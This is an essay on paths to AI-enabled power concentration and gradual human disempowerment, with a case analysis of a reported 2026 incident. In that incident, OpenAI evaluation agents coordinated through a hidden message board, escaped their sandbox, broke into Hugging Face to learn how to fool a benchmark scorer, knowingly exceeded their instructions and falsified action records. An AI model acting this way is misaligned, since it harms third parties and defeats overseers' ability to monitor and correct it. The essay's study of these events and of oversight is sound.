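*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) was published in November 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle very advanced AI. The version posted on the forum LessWrong estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold would put the chance of rule by a few coming about this way at about 11.5%.

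Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes involving only the leaders of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The author's main reason for the lower figure is that governments can notice a company gaining too much power and step in.

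The author acknowledges that these numbers are rough. They have wide ranges and combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages, and the events of 2026 give it some support. The US government switched off a company's best models in a day and shut the company out of military work for months. But both measures concerned products the government knew about. If a company had a large lead in ability and kept its best system for internal use, officials might not see what they needed to stop.

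Counting vetoes is especially misleading when an elected leader and a company work together, because the Banzhaf index treats the parties as separate. If a release or a weapons programme needs the agreement of a company, an auditor and a regulator, the index gives each a third of the voting power. But if the regulator's superiors have a private understanding with the company, only the auditor is still a check. A list of vetoes should therefore include who appoints, pays or can dismiss each party.

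### Would rivals check one another?

Others expect competition to provide the restraint that formal vetoes can't. Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. Restraint came after the Soviet Union and then others got the bomb, and he thinks the same logic may apply to AI. According to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, Altman says the world is better off with several AI efforts competing with different approaches, and that one of the two ways AI could go badly wrong is for one person, company or country to become far too powerful. He runs one of the competitors, so he would be unlikely to say otherwise, but he may still be right.

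80,000 Hours accepts that power might stay spread out without any special effort. AI research might never speed itself up dramatically, or the effect might fade quickly and let slower companies catch up. If companies keep competing for customers, ordinary people will also have access to very capable models. But 80,000 Hours worries that these adjustments might take longer than AI progress allows.

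The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. Each nuclear power could still retaliate after an attack, so attacking first made little sense, but a company or country whose AI is six months behind may be unable to retaliate. Adding competitors makes it less likely that one will dominate the rest, since it would have to overcome all of them. But it also makes an accident more likely, because any one careless company could release a dangerous model. If each of five companies independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%.

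A balance of power between rivals also does not protect the people who live under them. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other for forty years, but this did not give Soviet citizens a vote. Two governments with automated armies could deter each other indefinitely without either needing the consent of its own soldiers. Even counting a few advisers on each side, fewer than 25 people might be in control.

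## Whether institutions still serve people they no longer need

Soviet citizens had some influence over their rulers even without free elections, because the state needed them to mine coal, run its offices and serve in its army. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of what institutions do for people depends on this kind of need. If AI did the work instead, people could lose their influence without a coup or a takeover.

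People keep institutions roughly in line with their wishes in two ways. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without trying, because a government that wants a strong economy has to keep its workers healthy and teach them to read, whatever it thinks of them. Kulveit and colleagues think the second way matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

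### Two earlier versions of the argument

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a similar decline. Machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure, and it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. Measures like this are useful at first but gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. Police forces might end up suppressing complaints, and advisers might trick investors into thinking they had done good with their profits. Christiano attributes this to a failure to build AI systems that try to do what people intend.

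In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) relied less on that condition. He imagined companies automating their management to keep up with competitors. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Competition leads to the same result whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. Countries with strict rules loosen them or become less important. Antitrust law doesn't help, because it is based on harm to consumers and the goods are cheap. Critch wanted developers to give each system good goals, but he thought someone would probably also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

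### How people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state

In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. People earn money by producing things, and they decide what others produce by how they spend it. If AI does most of the work, people lose their main source of income and, unless someone redistributes the money, much of their influence as consumers.

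Companies would have several reasons to replace workers with AI. An AI model can be copied in minutes, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety laws that don't apply to software. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate. Rising wages could be a misleading early sign. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for some time and then collapse before AI can do every task.

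"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, living on dividends or state payments, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities.

With culture, the protection is that ideas have needed people to spread them. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, although many harmful beliefs have lasted for centuries. This limit does not apply to an idea that AI systems write, recommend and repeat to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting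 can now produce the same persona in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, so this is weak evidence of a threat to human culture, but it shows an idea spreading partly because models reproduce it easily.

States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for the officials and judges who apply the law. This dependence has often pushed rulers to share power. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments that needed educated workers invested in schools, and democracy followed after about two generations. Automation would weaken this pressure and make it easier to carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. Laws that AI systems write and interpret could also become so complicated that citizens couldn't use them without AI.

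### When a state lives on automated firms

Some governments already depend very little on their people's work. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives mainly on income from oil or another resource instead of taxes on its citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares such states with a future in which governments and companies get their income from AI. In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago notes that resource-dependent states do worse than more diverse economies at improving ordinary people's living standards. A ruler with oil money can pay soldiers and supporters without making the population productive.

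An example shows how the incentive changes. Suppose a state taxes wages at 30% and company profits at 20%. Automation then doubles the economy but cuts wages' share of it from 60% to 10%.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 600 | 200 |
| Total profits | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax on profits | 80 | 360 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 420 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |

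The state has 62% more money, but it depends far less on workers. Suppose it can spend 15 on either schools, which would raise wages by 10%, or the electricity grid, which would raise profits by 10%. Before automation, schools bring in 18 in extra tax and the grid brings in 8. After automation, schools bring in 6 and the grid brings in 36. A government that cared only about revenue would switch from schools to the grid.

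The example assumes that tax rates stay the same, that companies can't avoid tax by moving abroad, and that a government cares only about revenue. It also treats workers and company owners as different people. If every citizen held shares, the state would still depend on taxing its citizens' income, though it would no longer depend on their work.

Elections are the most important factor missing from the comparison with resource-rich states. Retired people pay little tax on wages, yet many governments treat them well because they vote. That suggests votes can protect people who don't work, although today's pensioners live in states that still need their children's labour. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. The resource curse itself is also disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries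 over many decades and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. The comparison is therefore better evidence about states with weak institutions than about established democracies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and says AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

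### Why one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, culture and the state can spread damage as well as correct it. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but a company that earns more by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, which help it replace more.

Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the state makes it more vulnerable to whoever influences the voters.

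How serious this is depends on the strength of the links. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence on some scale. Each point costs them $a$ points of political influence, and each point of political influence they lose costs them another $b$ points of economic influence. If $ab$ is below 1, the total economic loss is

$$\frac{10}{1-ab}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, the total is about 13 points, and if both are 0.9, it is about 53. If $ab$ is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured $a$ or $b$, and they would probably change over time.

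The signs of $a$ and $b$ could even differ. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and portray a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. If losing their jobs makes people organise and gain political influence, $a$ is negative. With $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.5$, the total loss is 8 points, less than the original 10.

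Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could similarly cause major conflict before AI has replaced many workers. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". The staff appeals and proposed emergency powers of 2026 fit this account better than one in which society doesn't notice what is happening.

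But opposition can come too late. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. Opposition eventually worked, and smoking in the United States has fallen by more than half since the 1960s. That opposition relied on doctors, voters and courts that the industry couldn't replace, and people may not have as much time or as many independent allies against AI companies.

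### Slow adoption and ordinary controls

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that people will stop being needed. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, not in the sense of unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods from product development and from adoption, which depends on how quickly people and organisations change. Electric motors did little for factory productivity for almost 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around them.

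Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of cases.

They expect people to stay in control through audits, monitoring, limits on what systems can access and automatic shut-offs. Companies would have a commercial reason to use these, because uncontrolled AI systems make expensive mistakes, and regulators can act where the market fails. People would increasingly work on deciding what AI should do and checking that it does it, just as industrial workers moved from lifting things to operating machines.

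Slow adoption alone doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability, and a loss of influence over fifty years is still a loss. The prediction about supervision is a much better answer, because employers and governments will keep needing people if AI systems always need people to direct them. AI systems do seem to need that direction for now, given how badly models did on METR's tests of judgement in November. Whether they always will is less certain, since chess engines eventually got so good that a human partner had nothing to add.

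The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They think treating large language models as agents in the making is a category error, and compare the models to markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which all systematically reorganise relationships between people. When someone asks a chatbot for advice, the answer draws on text by many authors, so the user has a relationship with those authors even though it feels like talking to a machine. In their view, the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. Farrell and Shalizi expect the future to be messier than any story about an all-powerful AI, because imperfect technology will meet imperfect institutions.

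If Farrell and Shalizi are right, the question to ask about any use of AI is who gains power over whom. When a benefits office automates its decisions, the ministers who set the rules may gain power while claimants and junior staff lose it. This usefully corrects talk of "humanity" losing power as a single group. But their claim about agents fits poorly with an incident in 2026, when an agent looking for spending data broke into a Medicare portal that nobody had told it to attack. Their comparison also gives some support to the people they criticise, because markets and bureaucracies have often harmed people without wanting anything. The main difference is that every bureaucracy so far has needed officials, and Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI will produce one that can run without them.

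### Would AI systems keep to our laws?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, accepts that AI systems may come to hold most of the power. He expects them to compromise, trade and obey laws because fighting is wasteful and risky, even against a weak opponent. A system would usually gain more resources by getting rich than by fighting, and no single system could seize everything because others would be about as strong. Since the laws would develop from today's, he thinks people would probably keep their property and could live well on their investments. Barnett also favours giving AI systems legal rights, which would give them less reason to revolt. He has put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at about 10%.

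This is a good argument against expecting a war, but less reassuring about a gradual loss of power. Barnett's hopeful outcome, in which people are wealthy but relatively powerless, is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The two sides disagree mainly about how bad this outcome would be and how long it would last, not whether it might happen. Laws can change, and those with the most military and economic power have often taken property from weaker groups. Barnett can reply that AI systems would want secure property rights for themselves, and that taking people's property would set a dangerous precedent. But this concern about precedent protects people only if AI systems think the same rule covers human property and their own. European colonists, for example, respected one another's land titles while ignoring those of the people already living there.

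A fast transition could also be difficult. If AI systems came to own nearly all capital within a few years but had no vote, human governments would be tempted to tax it heavily or seize it, and the AI systems would have a reason to resist.

### Can good advice stop the drift?

If developers make AI systems that honestly serve their users, a shareholder's AI adviser would warn her when a company she partly owned was acting against her interests, and a senator's would explain a law's actual effects. Nobody could deceive investors in the way Christiano feared. Honest automated companies could also take part in Critch's production web, trade as efficiently as other companies, and spend their profits as their owners wished. It is hard to see how those owners would lose control. More likely, a small number of shareholders and officials would hold most of the power, which would be bad for everyone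 else but would not disempower all of humanity.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that the drift can continue even if every AI system does what it is told. If an adviser warns a chief executive that replacing staff will harm society, she can stop her own company from doing it, but not her competitors. A laboratory that would like to pause if others did is in much the same position.

How much market share a company would lose by keeping people in charge depends on how fast companies grow. Suppose companies that keep people in charge grow by 7% a year and fully automated ones by 10%, and each group starts with half of the market. After 25 years, the companies run by people still have about a third. If AI raises the growth rates to 70% and 100% a year, they have only about a sixth after ten years. Governments would have decades to pass a law that applied to every company in the slow case, but in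 the fast case the companies that wanted such a law would soon have little influence.

Good advisers could help with this too, by negotiating agreements and checking that others keep them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest that AI delegates could represent people's interests. Honest advice would therefore probably prevent losses that people don't notice. It would be less effective against losses that everyone notices but no one can stop alone without being put at a disadvantage. The hardest of these are between countries, because no government can pass a law for all of them.

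Owning capital may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, however, so the example also partly supports Barnett.

### Does more power for AI mean less for people?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales shows that people must lose power when AI systems gain illegitimate power over them, but not when AI systems gain the power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes more powerful, and so do the patients. Many arguments about AI assume instead that people must lose whatever power AI systems gain. Instrumental convergence concerns the power to do things, so it doesn't imply human disempowerment without a further argument.

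Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose power:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people can no longer build good lives for themselves.
- Disenfranchisement: people lose their influence over where civilisation is going.

People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, for example if they kept most of the Earth's resources while AI systems built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

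Bales thinks the worst outcomes mostly require AI systems with very large, long-term goals. Domination also requires them to be strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need human labour or fear human resistance. Even then, trade might take fewer resources than force. He concludes that the likelihood of radical disempowerment is unsettled.

His argument is about AI systems that actively seize power, and he largely sets gradual change aside. In a footnote he allows that many systems with modest aims could together take the resources people need, like locusts stripping vegetation. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this kind of combined effect, so doubts about whether any one system will have vast ambitions do little to weaken their case. Trade also protects people less in their scenario than in his, because people need something to sell and their labour may be worth very little.

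His categories still help clarify what evidence a gradual scenario needs. Relative disempowerment is mainly disenfranchisement, while absolute disempowerment includes incapacitation. Evidence that people are losing influence over the economy supports a claim of relative disempowerment, but it does not show that they will go hungry.

### What an observer could measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence directly, but they give figures for only a few of the possible measures. The government revenue figure in the table below combines individual income tax and payroll taxes from US federal accounts for 2024. Corporate income tax made up only about 11% of federal revenue, so the United States is still much closer to the "before" column of the tax example.

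| What to measure | Current figure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | About 60% in the United States | It can fall for reasons other than AI |
| Consumer spending as a share of GDP | Around 70% in the United States | A few rich households or state payments could keep it high |
| Share of government revenue from personal income and payroll taxes | About 84% of US federal revenue | Some income tax falls on investments |
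| Share of public decisions that AI makes | No comprehensive figure | A count of AI systems doesn't show how many decisions each one makes |
| How often human reviewers overturn AI decisions | No comprehensive figure | A low rate may mean accurate AI or careless reviewers |
| Share of popular content that AI creates | No agreed figure | People and AI often write together |

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how many major corporate decisions they make and how complex laws have become. No single measure is enough, because labour's share of income could stay at 60% while AI took over most government decisions, or fall sharply while voters kept full control of the state.

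The rate at which reviewers overturn decisions is especially easy to misread, because it can be the same whether people have control or hardly any. Suppose AI decides 10,000 benefit claims and human reviewers overturn 200 of them, or 2%. The AI may have made 200 mistakes and the reviewers caught them all. Or it may have made 1,000 and the reviewers missed 800, because they approved most decisions without looking closely.

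An agency could find out which is happening by secretly giving reviewers 100 deliberately wrong decisions and counting how many they catch. The decisions would concern invented claims, so nobody would lose a payment. If these mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones, the reviewers should catch nearly all of them in the first case and about 20 in the second. The agency would also have to check whether the mistakes they catch are corrected, because reviewers have no influence if the original decision still stands.

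## Applying the four questions to the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

Failing to correct a known problem also mattered at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff saw agents misbehaving during a test, investigated and let the test continue. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each task names a flaw in a program. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure everything its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards its products use to block hacking. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

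METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI later found that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories.

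The dates below come from OpenAI's incident report and METR's investigation, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
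| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract confidential data from Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives a new alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |

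On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its own investigators had found that an attacker had taken them.

### Could weaker models have done it?

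Weaker models probably would not have carried out the attack in the same way, because some of the steps relied on previously unknown software flaws that they would be less likely to find. But model size alone doesn't explain the attack. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. The two models are comparable in scale, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be more persistent and to work with other agents.

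METR and OpenAI haven't published how many agents of each kind were running, so those percentages don't show that the research model was more likely to attack. If 95% of all agents used the research model, both kinds would have joined the attack at the same rate.

Each model's results are better evidence. Agents using the research model carried out the main series of break-ins. One Sol agent got into a Hugging Face machine by repeating a method another agent had discovered, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider access. Sol might not have been able to lead the attack, but it could take part once other agents had shared their methods.

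Sharing also made the group more capable than its members. METR thinks the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. One agent was running low on its task budget, so it passed its notes to another with far more left, which then sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that coordinator. A time horizon measured on single agents would not reflect this added capability.

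### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

The first explanation was ordinary cheating. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hugging Face's investigators also saw the intrusion as an attempt to cheat.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer, the program that marks each attempt, worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

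METR's evidence for this is good but not conclusive. Its AI tools analysed the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. It also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for the analysis, and couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it.

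If METR is right, the agents were pursuing a goal that came from their task, and nothing suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face or had plans beyond the evaluation. Their behavior fits only part of the theory of instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, which are useful for almost any task. But the theory also predicts that agents will protect themselves, as Omohundro's chess robot would, and some of these agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that the others could use the results.

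A goal limited to a test still led to a serious attack, because the agents gave so little weight to staying within bounds. Their instructions allowed them to use only the named flaw. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. None tried to alert a person, and only three to six considered it.

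At least some agents questioned their plan and then carried on, which is evidence against Archer and Suhendra's view that such incidents come from an inability to step back and question a plan. Clearer boundaries might still have helped, but these agents already knew they were crossing one.

OpenAI had set these goals unintentionally. It found that the research model's training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings when the expected tools didn't work, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. The evaluation then gave agents a reason to probe again, because no model has ever solved 198 of OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

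OpenAI has also run something close to a test that changes only one factor. In a new evaluation, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software setup from its products. If the same reduction had applied to the July attack, about seven agents would have taken part instead of 700. The real effect could have been larger or smaller, since most agents joined after others had shown them how. The result is also preliminary and may come from a different model, because OpenAI locked away the research model after the attack.

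### Who could have stopped the runs?

The attack was fast. Agents took about 76 hours to get from the open internet to confidential data at Hugging Face. Once they could run commands there, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face later reconstructed 7,677 actions from 11 July alone, or about one every 11 seconds.

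The warnings came much more slowly. OpenAI's on-call staff had two weeks between the first alert and the break-in, and they had already linked the activity to the evaluation and the message board. They noticed early enough but made the wrong decision. A faster alarm would not have helped if they had just made the same decision sooner.

OpenAI had another chance after the July outage. Its staff replaced the compromised service and fixed the flaw that had let agents take control of it, then resumed the evaluations two days after discovering the problem. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was, although other staff had seen it in May and June. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

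Hugging Face had less power over timing. It could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it couldn't stop OpenAI's evaluation, and by then the agents had already copied private data.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once, ending their runs early. METR couldn't establish why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the agents had failed to find anything useful about the scorer. Whatever ended those runs seems to have limited the attack more than any decision OpenAI is known to have made that week.

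OpenAI says its new monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff who receive a serious alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 19 July, they took about five and a half hours to stop the evaluation after an alert. With a day's warning, even that would have been fast enough to stop it before the break-in, as long as they decided to do so.

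### Who was responsible, and to whom?

The ExploitGym benchmark's academic maintainers had no part in OpenAI's evaluation, according to the passage Schneier quotes. OpenAI chose the models, switched off the safeguards, built the enclosure, watched for problems and approved the restart. Hugging Face carried much of the risk but had no say in any of this.

OpenAI also had two internal bodies that could have acted as a check: the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders. OpenAI says both reviewed the investigation and repairs, but it doesn't mention either in its account of the decisions to continue on 27 June and to restart on 7 July.

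In its incident report, OpenAI cites no legal duty to disclose the attack, though it may still have had one. It presents its disclosures as a way to share lessons with the industry. Staying silent would have been risky in any case, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in their evidence.

The outside investigation also depended on OpenAI's permission. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, set the range of dates, agreed on seven questions with them and could remove non-public information from the text. METR took no payment and says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. It also admits that it knew its report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions.

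The agreed questions covered the agents' reasoning and behaviour, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The public therefore has independent evidence about why agents joined the attack, but only OpenAI's own account of why its staff let the evaluation continue. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* suggested that companies be legally required to accept independent investigations of serious incidents, with access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

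### Changing one factor at a time

In the change-one-factor test, the outcome is whether agents from OpenAI's evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July. Every answer combines reported facts with inference.

| Question | Change | Likely result | Reported fact | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | OpenAI tests only weaker models | A smaller attack or none | The research model's agents led the break-ins | Weaker models would not have found another way in |
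| Goals | The same models get the instructions and setup from OpenAI's products | Far fewer attackers, perhaps none | These cut similar behaviour over 100-fold in a later test | The effect would hold for the research model and for a large group of agents |
| Timing | OpenAI stops the evaluation on 27 June and keeps it off through July | No attack from this evaluation | Staff had an alert and advised against stopping | No other evaluation would have led to the same attack |
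| Institutions | An independent reviewer must approve the restart on 7 July | Possibly no attack | OpenAI restarted before the responsible leaders understood the agents' communication | The reviewer would have learned about it and refused |

The timing answer is the most certain because agents in a stopped evaluation can't attack anyone. The institutions answer is the least certain because a reviewer with the same information as OpenAI's leaders might well have approved the restart. Being more certain about timing doesn't mean it had more power than the other factors, since the test can't rank changes that would each have prevented the attack.

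### Where the repairs conflict

All four accounts support keeping the evaluation off in early July until OpenAI understood what the agents had been doing. They support different changes after that, some of which interfere with each other.

Someone who holds the goals account would want evaluations to include the instructions that worked so well in OpenAI's later test. But an evaluation with those instructions would no longer measure what the model could do for a user who removed them, so someone who holds the capabilities account would leave the restraints off and build a stronger enclosure. OpenAI is doing some of both, with separate layers of network isolation and more training against unauthorised actions.

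Trying to improve the models' goals could also make monitoring less reliable. The agents researched ways to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records it examined. But they did not seem interested in hiding their reasoning, so a monitor that reads it could have raised an early alarm. If OpenAI penalised bad reasoning in training, the models might learn to hide it from such a monitor. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on this reasoning.

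An automatic shutdown would address much of the concern about timing, but on the institutions account, it also matters who may restart the evaluation. OpenAI plans to specify who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it. Both roles would belong to OpenAI, so these changes would not give Hugging Face or any other potential victim a say.

An analyst who relied on only one account could easily misread the case. Someone who looked only at capabilities might propose a limit on model size, which wouldn't have separated the research model from Sol. Someone who looked only at goals might think removing the impossible tasks was enough, but on 19 July agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure in a run where they also solved a task in the intended way. Someone focused on speed might ask for faster alarms and overlook the two weeks in which staff already had an alarm.

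An institutions analyst might see the attack as an incident response failure, the view in the title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). OpenAI's response did fail, but better procedures alone would not have made the models less willing to attack, and OpenAI would still have had to rely on staff to catch every attempt.

### What one attack cannot settle

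We can't tell from this attack how often evaluations go this badly. Investigators studied it because it went wrong, and METR did not ask whether it was part of a wider pattern. In this evaluation, most of the agents never joined the message board. But of the 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. A small change in how easily agents could find one another might therefore have made the attack much larger or prevented it.

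The attack is also weak evidence about whether a few people could use AI to gain control of a country or company. Nobody at OpenAI ordered it, and the agents were ignoring their instructions, whereas a leader planning a coup would need systems that reliably followed orders. But the agents often accepted assignments from a coordinator with no official authority, and very few refused to join. That is a reason to test whether models would refuse an illegal order from a person, though we can't infer from it how they would respond to one.

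Slow institutional change is even harder to see in a single incident. People at both companies could still shut systems down, replace credentials and change the rules, and OpenAI later paused some of its training, but this doesn't show whether governments or employers will need people less in twenty years. METR's investigators did depend on AI to read the agents' records, because there was far too much for people to read in six days. To find out whether people are losing the ability to oversee AI without its help, researchers would have to compare many such investigations over several years and examine how often people could check the AI's conclusions themselves.

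## Choosing a rule that acts where the power is

Governments have to choose rules before anyone has years of such comparisons. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma, because acting too early can entrench a bad policy and acting too late can leave people exposed to serious harm. California tried to ease the problem with SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. It makes developers disclose how they manage risks, which gives lawmakers better evidence for the next law.

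The four accounts lead to different rules. Comparing these rules requires knowing what triggers each one, who enforces it, how it could fail and what would reveal the failure. Some of the best-known measures are not yet in force or are not laws.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | European Commission, since August 2026 |
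| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits and most other duties start in January 2028 | State attorney general |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; auditors must register from 2029 | Government Operations Agency |
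| California's November recommendations | Not law; the legislature returns on 7 December | Nobody yet |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Nobody |
| OpenAI's safety case proposal | Not law | Nobody yet |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). These states' laws could therefore become a national standard in practice, but courts could also strike them down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that a December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws.

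### What a computing threshold catches

The EU and the American states use computing power as a stand-in for ability, because a developer knows how much it plans to use before anyone can test the model. For a large language model, the number of operations in training is roughly

$$C = 6ND,$$

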